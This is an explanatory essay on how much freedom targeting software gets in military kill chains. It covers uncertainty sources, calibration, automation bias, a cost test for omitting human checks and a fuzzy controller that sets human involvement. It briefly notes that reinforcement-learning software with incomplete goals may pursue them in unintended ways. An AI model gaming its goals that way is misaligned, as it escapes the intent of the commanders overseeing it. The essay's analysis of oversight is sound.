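# Matching a machine's freedom to uncertainty in military human-machine teams

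## The kill chain, machine autonomy and uncertainty

Armed forces divide the work of finding and attacking targets between people and machines. Software searches satellite images for vehicles, follows them across hours of video, suggests which weapon to use and, in some systems, steers the weapon in its last seconds of flight. People and automated systems that share one task and depend on each other's output form a human-machine team. Some researchers dislike the word "team" because they regard the machine as a tool that a person uses. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, from the US National Academies, keeps the word because the members depend on each other, but adds that this does not make them equal in authority or responsibility.

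How much a military human-machine team should leave to the machine depends on the job and on how sure anyone can be that the machine is right. One proposed rule is that the machine's freedom should match the uncertainty of the situation it works in. Applying this rule requires terms for the steps of an attack, degrees of machine freedom and kinds of uncertainty.

### The steps of an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting for US forces as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. For targets that turn up during an operation, US forces work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for this sequence. Allies use variants, and in NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy refers to a chain with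 an extra "exploit" step before assessment.

An invented example shows what happens at each step. An enemy rocket launcher, a heavy truck carrying launch tubes, fires on a base and drives to a village, where its crew parks it under trees.

In the *find* step, an analyst or software might notice a long shape in drone imagery, and staff must decide whether it deserves a closer look. They can nominate it as a potential target, hand it to a slower planning process, keep looking, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things that forces may not attack. If they mistake a logging truck for a launcher, the false positive goes on to the next step, where somebody may still catch it. If they miss a launcher under trees, no later step will correct the false negative, because the later steps work only on what this one passes to them. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the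 Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, see only one remedy for missed targets, which is for analysts to spot-check the raw sensor data without prompting from the software.

In the *Fix* step, more sensors turn towards the vehicle so that the staff can positively identify it and locate it accurately enough for the weapon they may use. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach. At this point, they can mistake a civilian crane truck, or a friendly launcher of the same make, for an enemy launcher. They can also identify the vehicle correctly but get its coordinates wrong by eighty metres, which could put the warhead on a farmhouse.

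In the *track* step, sensors must follow the vehicle from the fix until the attack is over. The team may become unsure whether it is still watching the same truck, for example if the launcher drives under a bridge and a lorry of similar length comes out on the other side. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the team to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. A loss that nobody notices is worse, because the team then applies the identification to the wrong truck.

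At *target*, people decide whether to attack and with what. They check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, choose a weapon, make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in its path, and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. The possible errors differ in kind from those at earlier steps. People may count the farmhouse as empty when a family is in the cellar, or miss that the launcher is out of rockets and no longer matters to the commander's purpose.

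*Engage* covers the order, its transmission and the attack itself. A missile can be in the air for minutes, long enough for a bus to stop beside the launcher, so identification has to continue throughout. The crew may also misunderstand the order, or a missile with its own seeker may lock onto the wrong vehicle.

Finally, the team uses its sensors again to *assess* whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike a second time. From above, a burning decoy of wood and canvas looks much like a burning launcher, and a team that counts the decoy as a kill will stop looking for the real launcher while its crew reloads. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the first assessment does not generally support a recommendation to attack again, although a confirmed miss may.

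In practice, the steps follow a looser order than this account suggests. An armed drone that spots the launcher itself can complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and approval may then take much less time.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, in which staff plan attacks on targets they already know about, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or change too late for the plan. Lowrance and colleagues put the usual lead time for deliberate targeting at 24 to 96 hours. Dynamic targeting takes place during the current day's operations, and sometimes the whole kill chain has to run in minutes.

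The U.S. Air Force says that deliberate and dynamic targeting follow the same steps in substance and differ only in timing, so it is a mistake to equate deliberate with buildings and dynamic with vehicles. For example, staff may know months ahead that an enemy brigade owns rocket launchers, decide which weapon suits them and set the conditions for approval, but not know where the launchers are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly describe mobile ballistic missiles as "known but not located". Staff can do much of the target step in advance, but they must find, fix and track the launchers on the day, so most of the time pressure falls on those three steps.

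The same standards of diligence apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but haste can leave staff with a less detailed description of a dynamic target by the time it is attacked. The U.S. Air Force lists other drawbacks: less thought about fuses and angles of attack, reliance on whatever munitions the nearest aircraft is carrying, which may not suit the job, and less time to coordinate with friendly forces. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, describes a strike on 7 April 2003, when somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. Saddam Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December.

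Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between large armies to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that have moved since anyone last saw them. More of the work would shift from deliberate to dynamic targeting. If an analyst has to re-inspect every detection, a queue forms, and each minute in it gives a launcher more time to leave or fire again. Avoiding this delay is the main military argument for letting machines do more.

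### Grading the freedom of a machine

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, where the operator cannot direct every movement. They proposed ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the levels run roughly as follows:

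1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
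10. It decides and does everything and takes no account of the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons, because the machine no longer waits for the operator's approval and acts unless the operator objects.

A single number, however, cannot describe a system that automates some functions more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each function has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. A radar that scans the sky by itself but leaves its operator to interpret the echoes scores high on the first function and low on the second. They argue that a designer should choose each setting mainly by how it affects people's workload, understanding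 of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

The four functions fit the kill chain only loosely. Find and fix consist mostly of acquiring and analysing information, target of deciding, and engage of acting. But the functions recur inside each step. For example, steering a camera to keep the launcher in view is an action within the track step. It is therefore useful to distinguish the machine's degree of freedom, meaning how much it may select, decide or do at a given step without a person's input, from its position, meaning the step at which it has that freedom.

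Common labels blur the two. People say that a human is "in the loop" when the machine needs a person's approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when it acts under supervision and the person can intervene. Two invented systems for hunting the rocket launcher would both earn the label "human in the loop":

| Step | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts search the video | Software searches and flags vehicles |
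| Fix | Analysts identify the vehicle | Software classifies and locates it |
| Track | An operator steers the camera | Software follows the vehicle |
| Target | Software suggests a weapon; an officer decides | Software recommends the strike and the weapon; an officer approves |
| Engage | A crew fires and guides the missile | A crew fires; the missile guides itself |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage | Software estimates the damage; analysts review it |

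In both columns an officer authorises the attack. The officer using System A relies on colleagues who have looked at the vehicle and can answer questions about it. The officer using System B sees a location, a label and a recommendation, and is not told about the vehicles the software passed over. System B is still a decision support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides, but it produces most of the information the officer uses to decide. Lowrance and colleagues propose a partly similar division of work, in which AI may detect targets, match them with weapons and check for friendly forces in the way, while a person does the final validation and authorisation.

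The National Academies committee recommended asking whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that act and perhaps very little for anything else. The committee also cited conditions that Boardman and Butcher set out in 2019 for a NATO working group on meaningful human control. The person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect the system's behaviour, time to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An officer who has four seconds and a green button is in the loop but does not meet several of these conditions.

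Scales of this kind describe systems better than they predict results. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and reported that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance there. A commander can see from the grade for each step what the machine may do, but testing is needed to find out how well the team will perform.

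### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose a detector labels 95 out of 100 vehicles correctly in tests. That figure is an average over the test images, but the commander needs to know whether the label on a particular truck is right, given the terrain, the weather and the enemy. Doubt about that particular label is context-specific uncertainty. It has several sources, which call for different remedies.

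*Sensor noise* is the most familiar source of uncertainty. Cloud, distance, vibration or a weak signal leaves too little detail in the image. More passes help if their errors are independent. If one pass misses the launcher one time in five, two independent passes both miss it one time in twenty-five. A second pass through the same cloud helps much less.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on summer images of exposed targets, which then receives winter images of targets under partial cover. The classifier may misidentify these targets even when the images are sharp. Looking again with the same software tends to repeat the error, and the lasting fix is to collect winter images and retrain.

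With *enemy deception*, an opponent chooses the machine's inputs. The launcher's crew can hang netting, build a decoy or park beside a school bus, and will repeat whatever works. Test results are a poor guide to how the machine will handle this, because they average over conditions that nobody chose to cause a failure, while an opponent looks for the worst case. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists spoofing and other hostile manipulation among the reasons why military AI remains brittle and why armed forces keep people in or on the loop.

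The hardest source of uncertainty is a *question with no checkable answer*. Somebody can inspect an object to check whether it is a launcher, but there may be no way to check whether its crew means to fire tonight, and if the team destroys the launcher at dusk, nobody will ever find out. Whether the risk to the farmhouse is worth accepting is a judgement, so no label in a data set can mark it correct. U.S. Air Force doctrine recognises part of this difficulty in its three levels of identification: friend, foe or neutral; type of platform; and intent, which staff determine "when possible". It also states that a target's function within the enemy's system is often impossible to observe directly, so conclusions about it can involve speculation. Without checkable answers, nobody can measure an error rate, even with more sensors or training data.

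### Confidence scores and the people who read them

Most image classifiers give each label a confidence score, which looks like a ready-made measure of uncertainty. The network produces a raw number z for each class. The softmax function then turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. The score for class *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes. Raw numbers of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "cargo truck" become scores of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

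Lowrance and colleagues read these shares as the probability that each type of target is present. Softmax alone does not guarantee that. It divides a total of 1 among the classes on the system's list, so a crane truck, which is not on the list, can still be labeled a launcher with a score of 0.94. Whether the score can be trusted depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated detector gives a hundred vehicles a score of 0.9, about ninety of them are labeled correctly.

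Engineers can measure a machine's calibration only by checking its answers, and a measurement made on summer images may not hold in winter. They may have nothing to check against when the machine estimates the intentions of a launcher's crew, however precise the number on the screen.

A person who checks the output is supposed to catch errors that the score doesn't reveal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard. An analyst who would have called a blurred shape "unclear" may accept it as a launcher because the software has already drawn a box around it. In an invented example, software mislabels ten trucks in a hundred and an attentive analyst catches nine of the errors, so one gets through. If the same analyst accepts the label without checking half of the time, between five and six errors get through on average, even though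 the written procedure is the same.

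## The rule that freedom should match uncertainty, and the argument for it

Writers on military AI have proposed several versions of the rule that freedom should match uncertainty. All of them give the machine less freedom as its output becomes more doubtful, but they differ in what a commander is supposed to adjust.

Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wants commanders to be able to adjust how confident software must be before it labels anything a legitimate target. The report deals with a "sensor and firing network" that would identify enemy targets across a battlefield or a whole theatre of war, allocate weapons to them and launch those weapons, either on a person's order or with authority that a person gave in advance. A commander would turn up the "dialable" confidence level where civilians might be mixed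 in with military personnel and equipment, and could accept a lower but still demanding level where everyone and everything present is military. For example, if the software is looking for targets on an isolated military base and news arrives that students from a civilian school are visiting, the commander may need to raise the required confidence.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, applies the judgement to the whole team instead of the software alone. A commander would ask whether the people and machines together are good enough for a particular mission, environment and time. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that would set the level of human checking for each target.

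Raising the required confidence and adding a human check have different effects. If the commander at the base raises the required score from 0.90 to 0.99, the software flags fewer vehicles, but nobody reviews the ones it still flags. It also misses any real launchers that score between the two values. A human check doesn't change which vehicles are flagged, but a person reviews each label before the attack, which takes time. The required score is also only as reliable as the software's calibration.

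The school visit makes some labels more doubtful, because there are now people on the base who are not soldiers. It also makes mistakes much worse, even where the doubt stays the same, since a launcher is just as easy to recognize with a group of students beside it. A rule based only on uncertainty does not account for how much worse the mistakes would be.

### Why a good test score is not enough

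The argument for tying a machine's freedom to the situation starts with how software that performs well on average can fail in a particular place. Kuntz traces most errors to the training data, the algorithm's mechanism or the user's interpretation of the result.

One danger in the training data is drift, Kuntz's term for distribution shift that develops over time. In Kuntz's example, software learns from photographs of winter exercises to find Russian camps, then has to search for them during a spring invasion, when the trees are in leaf.

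An enemy can also create such a shift on purpose. In another of Kuntz's examples, a defender's software learns from years of observed flights that a missile always feints to the right before it homes in on its target. The software would have an excellent record until just before the war, when the enemy's programmers make the missile feint to the left.

Sometimes a correct label is still useless. Kuntz expects software that combines a vehicle's appearance, metal content and heat signature to recognise Russian tanks accurately in many conditions. But if a friendly army on the same battlefield also drives Russian tanks, the label "Russian tank" does not show whose tank it is. More training images of tanks will not help, but an officer who knows which units are on which road might be able to tell.

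For this reason, Kuntz separates accuracy from robustness. Accuracy concerns whether the software will identify an enemy tank, and only an enemy tank, in a particular battle. Robustness concerns whether software that worked before will work in a future operation whose details nobody knows yet. Soldiers in the field need accuracy, while the people who authorise an operation need robustness. In 2025, Kuntz saw no sign that the US Department of Defense had department-wide measures that could inform such decisions. Without these measures, officers who want to match a machine's freedom to uncertainty have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

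### What a person adds

Software's weakness in unfamiliar conditions supports the rule only if a person would do better, or would at least add something.

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data and processing power can often bring people closer to it. Identifying a vehicle type and matching a radio signal to a known transmitter are puzzles. A mystery involves things like the enemy's intentions, deception or shifting priorities. More data may not solve it, and people may be unable to tell whether they have solved it. Pfaff assigns computing, classifying and matching patterns to machines, and leaves understanding, setting priorities and accepting responsibility to people.

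This division gives people more of the work as a situation becomes less like a puzzle, but it isn't evidence that people are good at mysteries. Nobody can compare an officer's error rate with the software's on a question like whether a launcher's crew means to fire tonight. The question goes to the officer partly because somebody has to be accountable for the decision, and partly because the officer can notice that it is the wrong question, telephone the unit nearest the village, or decide that the answer doesn't matter because the launcher is a threat either way.

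For puzzles there is a more measurable argument, which holds even if people are no more accurate than machines. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that machine learning systems can match or exceed people on average and still fail in different ways, with errors that look nonsensical to a person. Because their errors differ, a person and a machine can catch each other's mistakes.

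Suppose that software mislabels ten civilian trucks in a hundred as launchers, and that an analyst working alone would also mislabel ten in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated and both must identify a vehicle as a launcher before an attack, only one truck in a hundred would be attacked by mistake. But the team would also miss more real launchers. If each fails to recognise ten in a hundred, both would recognise only 81, so the team would miss 19 instead of ten. The safety benefit is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. A good decoy on a clear day, for example, may look like a launcher to both.

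### A test for leaving out the check

A commander can compare the expected harm of attacking on the machine's label alone with that of having a person check the label first. Let *m* be the chance that the machine's label is wrong and *c* the chance that it is still wrong after a person has checked and accepted it. Let *W* be the harm from a wrong attack and *D* the harm from the delay that the check causes.

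Attacking without a check has an expected cost of *m* × *W*. Checking first costs *c* × *W* + *D*. Leaving out the check is therefore cheaper only if

(*m* − *c*) × *W* < *D*

The left side is the harm that the check prevents on average, and the right side is the drawbacks of checking. *D* has to include all of them, such as launchers that drive away while the analyst is looking and real launchers that the analyst wrongly rejects.

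The table applies the test to two invented situations. One unit of loss equals the military value of destroying one launcher. The check takes four minutes, and one launcher in five escapes during that time, so the delay loses 0.2 units on average in both situations.

| | Emptied training ground, summer | Village road, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label wrong (*m*) | 4% | 20% |
| Label still wrong after the check (*c*) | 1% | 5% |
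| Cost of a wrong attack (*W*) | 2 | 50 |
| Harm the check prevents, (*m* − *c*) × *W* | 0.06 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the delay (*D*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheaper choice | Leave out the check | Check |

A mistake on the training ground wastes a missile on a wreck and gives away the position of the unit that fired it, while a mistake in the village kills the people in a truck. There is no way to measure the value of a family against that of a rocket launcher, so somebody has to choose the figure of 50 and answer for it.

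The test and the rule give the same result here because the place with more uncertainty is also the place that needs the check. But the need for a check doesn't depend only on uncertainty, so a machine that is usually right may still warrant little freedom in a village. If the software performed as well in the village as on the training ground, with 4% of labels wrong before the check and 1% after it, the check would still prevent 1.5 units of harm, more than seven times the harm caused by the delay.

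The commander needs only a rough estimate of the error rates. Dividing the delay penalty of 0.2 by 50 gives 0.004, so in the village the check is worthwhile if it prevents more than four wrong attacks in a thousand. On the training ground, it would have to prevent more than a hundred in a thousand.

In some real systems, delay does more harm than a mistaken launch. Israel's Iron Dome tracks incoming missiles and launches interceptors on its own at those it assesses as heading for populated areas. Kuntz cites a reported 15 seconds from launch to impact, and estimates of $40,000 to $60,000 per interceptor. Wasting an interceptor is a small loss compared with letting a missile hit a town, at least while no aircraft carrying people is in the same airspace. The test therefore favours machine freedom here, even if many of the machine's assessments are doubtful.

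The test also gives an awkward result when the analyst can see no more than the software. If cloud covers the village, for example, both have the same unclear image. The check then prevents almost nothing and *m* − *c* is close to zero, so by this test, the check should be left out, however unreliable the label is. The test compares only attacking with the check and attacking without it, and omits the option of not attacking.

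If *e* is the chance that the label is wrong and *V* the value of destroying a real target, an attack is worthwhile only if (1 − *e*) × *V* is greater than *e* × *W*, which means *e* must be below *V* / (*V* + *W*). With *V* at 1, the limit is one in three on the training ground and one in 51, or about 2%, in the village. The software's 4% error rate is well within the training-ground limit. In the village, 5% of labels are still wrong after the human check, which is above the limit, so the team has to find better evidence or let the truck go. A useless human check therefore doesn't justify letting the machine proceed alone.

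### The same detector where targets are rare

Trial results do not directly give *m*, the share of flagged vehicles that are not targets, so a commander can easily put the wrong value into this test. Trials usually report a detector's sensitivity, the share of real targets it flags, and its specificity, the share of other objects it correctly ignores. To calculate *m* from these figures, the commander also needs to know how common targets are.

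If a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity scans 10,000 vehicles, half of them launchers, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 launchers and 250 of the 5,000 other vehicles, so 95% of its 5,000 alarms are right. If only 1% of the vehicles are launchers, it flags 95 of the 100 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so about 16% of its 590 alarms are right. In the notation of the test, *m* rises from 5% to 84% with no change in the software.

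For any share of targets *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*))

The arithmetic is easier with odds. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 1 before the alarm become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99, so the vehicle is still probably not a launcher.

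The share of targets can change during a campaign. Suppose a district contains 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers. The detector gives 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 68% are correct. A month later, the army has destroyed 90 of the launchers. Among the remaining 910 vehicles, the detector gives nine or ten correct alarms and still gives 45 false ones, so only about 17% are correct. Officers who gave the software more freedom because of its good first month would have done so when most of its alarms were false.

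Kuntz's dial can help with this problem, but a stricter setting makes the detector miss more launchers. Suppose it raises the specificity to 99.5% but lowers the sensitivity to 70%. If 1% of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the detector gives 70 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The share of correct alarms rises from 16% to 59%, but the detector misses 30 launchers instead of five.

A second sensor can also help. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 19 again, from 19:99 to 361:99, which gives a probability of about 78% that the vehicle is a launcher. The 2% limit in the village corresponds to odds of about 50:1, and reaching it from 1:99 takes three independent alarms. Independence is hard to get, because a decoy with a heater inside can fool both a camera and a heat sensor.

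### Why the step of the kill chain matters

The same wrong label can do different amounts of damage at different steps. Errors accumulate because later steps inherit them from earlier ones. If an attack has four steps that are each correct 95% of the time, with independent errors and no step correcting another, all four would be correct in about 81% of attacks (0.95⁴). Nearly one attack in five would contain an error, even though each step meets a 95% standard.

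Real chains can do better than this, because a later step may catch an earlier error, but they can also do worse. Kuntz notes that small errors in linked algorithms often cancel out, but can add up to a serious one if they are all in the same direction. In Kuntz's example, soldiers label pictures of everyday objects that guerrillas might be using, and software learns from the labels which objects are suspect. A second program then uses the results to plan a route for troops searching a village. The soldiers had worked in the villages with the worst guerrilla problems, so they marked many objects as suspect, which was right for those villages. In a village with hardly any guerrillas, the software leads tired or inexperienced troops to expect danger everywhere, which could get somebody killed.

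Kuntz divides the network's work into identifying and describing targets, allocating weapons to them, and firing. Inaccuracy is the main danger in the identification stage, because the allocation stage relies on its record of details such as whether a target is deep underground or has civilians around it. If the record is wrong, software can choose a weapon that fits the record but not the real situation. The record can also go out of date if nobody keeps watching, for example when a group of travellers stops beside a vehicle that was alone when staff validated it.

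The delegation test can take account of this if the expected harm from an error at a given step is the harm from a wrong attack multiplied by the chance that the error survives the later steps. Suppose staff in the village catch nine in ten false alarms after the find step. A false alarm at find then has an expected harm of 5 units instead of 50. An error as the missile homes in on its target has the full harm of 50, because the assess step that follows may reveal the mistake but can't prevent or undo the harm.

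This is the main reason for giving software more freedom to suggest targets than to attack them. Kuntz accepts lower accuracy from software that searches millions of hours of video for objects that look like roadside bombs, because analysts review what it finds without severe time pressure. Software that selects and attacks targets must be much more accurate, and Kuntz wants the secretary of defence to approve any such use in the rules of engagement before the operation begins. Kuntz also advises against using generative AI, which produces text and images, to select and attack targets for now, because nobody can predict precisely how often it will be wrong.

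Errors in an early step can still cause harm. The detector that searched 10,000 vehicles, of which 1% were launchers, produced 495 false alarms. If later steps catch nine out of ten, about fifty wrong attacks remain. The harm also depends on those later checks staying in place. If staff save time by dropping the second look in the fix step, the expected harm from a false alarm in the find step may rise tenfold, even though the find software has not changed. A commander therefore cannot set the machine's freedom at one step without knowing what people will do at the others.

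Information about uncertainty can also be lost before it reaches the decision-maker. A detector may give a vehicle a score of 0.6, but if the next screen shows only the word "launcher", the officer who approves the attack never learns that the software was close to undecided. In *Uncertainty Quantification*, Reed proposes a military standard for attaching quantified uncertainty to AI outputs as metadata, which would let the officer see the 0.6. This would help only to the extent that the scores are well calibrated.

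### When checkers stop checking

The delegation test assumes that the person doing the check removes a known share of the errors. In practice, that share depends on how the person has been working. Pfaff reports an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. A system that often fails keeps its operators alert, but people who only monitor a display lose concentration, and their unused skills decline.

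Kuntz describes an experiment that shows how far this trust can go. A robot was giving people a tour of a building when a fire alarm went off and smoke came from the hallways ahead. Clearly marked, smoke-free emergency exits were immediately to the left. The robot urged the group to follow it into the smoke, and most people did. The risk of such trust appears to be higher under time pressure, when the harm from delay also makes it most tempting to shorten the check.

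Still, the argument that Pfaff reports needs a condition. Suppose that an unreliable system gets 20% of its labels wrong and alert analysts catch nine out of ten of the errors, so two wrong labels in a hundred get through. A reliable system gets 1% wrong and its bored analysts catch only half of the errors, so one wrong label in two hundred gets through. The reliable system is still safer. It becomes more dangerous if its error rate rises to 20% in winter while the analysts go on catching half. Ten wrong labels in a hundred then get through, five times as many as with the unreliable system.

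The rule that freedom should match uncertainty has a weak point when conditions change. It lets people do less while conditions are familiar, then relies on them to take over after months with little practice. They may also not notice the change, since the software's output can look the same in winter as in summer.

It is uncertain how much attention declines in a real operations room. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on simulator studies of process control rather than targeting, but those studies are still a reason not to estimate the size of the effect from a general model. A unit can measure its own analysts instead. Kuntz recommends exercises in which something unusual in the scenario invalidates the software's assumptions, so that users learn to recognise when this happens. If the exercise staff also count how many of the resulting errors the analysts catch, they can estimate *c* for the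 delegation test.

People are also more likely to miss errors that fit their expectations. Kuntz calls the tendency to accept expected results and reject unexpected ones "user bias", and distinguishes it from automation bias. In the United States, judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. An analyst convinced that the enemy hides launchers in villages may question correct alarms from elsewhere but accept false ones from villages, making the human check weakest where a wrong attack would do the most harm.

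### Mission command and cut communications

Armies often respond to uncertainty by giving people more freedom. US Army doctrine from 2019, which Pfaff quotes, defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Under this approach, a lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed doesn't wait for headquarters to write a new plan. The army depends more on the lieutenant's freedom to act as the battle becomes more confused. Restraining a machine because of uncertainty therefore seems inconsistent.

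Human and machine freedom are related. The National Academies treat the autonomy of a person and of an AI system alike, as how independently each functions in an operation. If the same term applies to both, some other difference between them must explain why uncertainty should increase one's freedom and reduce the other's.

Much of the conflict disappears because mission command and the matching rule both give freedom to whoever is least uncertain about the case and can act in time. Under mission command, headquarters gives the lieutenant more freedom because headquarters is itself uncertain. The lieutenant can see the bridge, while the staff can see only a map symbol that may be out of date. Under the matching rule, a decision moves from software that is working outside its training to an analyst who can recognise what the software cannot.

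This answer sometimes favours the machine. A drone above the village may have a more up-to-date view of the truck than anyone at headquarters, so its software should have the freedom to judge where the truck is. But being on the spot may not reduce other uncertainties, such as whether a ceasefire began an hour ago or whether the people around the truck are refugees.

A machine also needs more precise orders than a lieutenant does. Commanders who practise mission command explain the purpose of an operation and leave much of the method open, because they expect subordinates to understand what the order does not spell out. Kuntz warns against doing this with reinforcement learning, a technique in which software works out the best strategy for a goal set by people. If the goal is incomplete, the software can pursue it in unintended ways, so Kuntz rules out general instructions such as to kill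 members of the opposing military. Kuntz instead recommends that programmers either make the software return to people for direction at regular and significant points, or limit the area and time in which it may operate.

The problem is harder when communications are cut, because the person who knows more may be out of reach. In Ukraine, Russian jamming broke the link between drones and their operators, and the Ukrainians responded in part with drones that use image recognition to identify the target and detonate without a signal. With no link, waiting for a human check means giving up the attack and losing the full value of the target.

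That greater drawback strengthens the case for machine freedom, but only within the error limit that applies to any attack. With the invented numbers used earlier, a drone over the emptied training ground may attack alone, because its 4% error rate is far below the limit of one in three. Over the village, its 20% error rate is ten times the limit of about 2%, so it should break off even though nobody can tell it to. Jamming removes a chance to check whether an attack is justified, but it does not make an unjustified attack acceptable.

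Before the drone takes off, someone has to program it to treat the training ground differently from the village. Kuntz argues that this kind of control, exercised through careful analysis well before a crisis, can be more meaningful than asking a frightened operator to approve a target in seconds. Kuntz concedes that trusting the AI may be the only option during an attack by a very fast missile. But decisions made in advance can also be wrong, because the person making them has to guess what the drone will meet. If refugees reach the training ground after take-off, the officer's estimate of how much harm a mistake would do is out of date, and the drone will still attack under the limits set for empty land.

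## Setting the level of human checking target by target

As long as communications hold, people can wait until a target appears before deciding how much of the software's work to check. In June 2022, Lowrance and colleagues at the US Army War College published a design for automating that decision. Their controller is a program that assigns each newly detected target a maximum, moderate or minimum level of human involvement.

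Setting the level of human checking for each target is meant to shorten the queue that forms when analysts re-inspect every detection. The designers compare this to driver assistance in cars, where software does much of the driving and a person takes over when the software's confidence drops or it behaves oddly.

### Two inputs and nine rules

The first input is the image classifier's confidence in its label, from 0 to 100. The second is the commander's tolerance for risk, set with a knob. A low setting produces more checking. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to turn the knob down in a city full of civilians, and up in open terrain or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. The setting may stay the same for hours, while the confidence changes with every target.

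Kuntz's dial would let commanders adjust the required confidence directly. Lowrance and colleagues decided against this because commanders would find it hard to translate the risk they accept into a classifier threshold. The worry is reasonable because, at the same threshold, the share of alarms that are false varies greatly with how common targets are. But a knob marked from low to high doesn't show commanders the error rate either.

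The controller combines the inputs with fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. With an ordinary cut-off at 70, a confidence of 69 would be "moderate" and 71 would be "high". In a fuzzy logic example from Lowrance and colleagues, a confidence of 80 might belong 85% to "high" and 15% to "moderate". These percentages come from the designer's choice of where each category begins and ends, and are not probabilities.

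Confidence and tolerance each have three categories, which makes nine combinations, and each combination has a rule. Lowrance and colleagues state three of the rules in words: low confidence with low tolerance gives maximum human involvement, moderate with moderate gives moderate involvement, and high with high gives minimum involvement. The other six entries in this table, marked with an asterisk, are assumptions that continue the pattern.

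| | Low tolerance | Moderate tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Maximum | Maximum* | Moderate* |
| **Moderate confidence** | Maximum* | Moderate | Minimum* |
| **High confidence** | Moderate* | Minimum* | Minimum |

The level of involvement determines which outputs a person must verify before the target moves on to the next step:

| Work | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
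|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying the target | A person verifies | A person verifies if confidence misses a strict threshold | Software alone |
| Choosing a weapon | A person verifies | Software alone | Software alone |
| Assessing the risk to civilians and friendly forces | A person verifies | A person verifies if the assessment misses a strict threshold | Software alone |
| Final validation and authorisation | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |

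The last row is the same throughout. A targeting officer, or another leader in the cell that controls artillery and missile fire, reviews the information and makes the final decision.

### A target with a confidence of 66

Lowrance and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a confidence of 66 and a risk tolerance of 33. The confidence lies midway between "moderate" and "high", so it belongs half to each. The risk tolerance belongs half to "low" and half to "moderate". This activates four rules, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

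The controller then gives each rule's output a value: 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. It multiplies each value by the strength of its rule and adds the results:

| Confidence | Tolerance | Output | Strength × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| High | Moderate | Minimum* | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
| Moderate | Low | Maximum* | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
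| High | Low | Moderate* | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| | | **Total** | **0.5** |

A total below 0.25 means minimum involvement, a total above 0.75 means maximum, and anything else means moderate, so this target gets moderate involvement. The result would change only if all three assumed rules were "maximum" (a total of 0.875) or all three were "minimum" (0.125). A confidence score of 66 would probably miss a strict threshold, so an analyst would look at the label before the target moved to the next stage.

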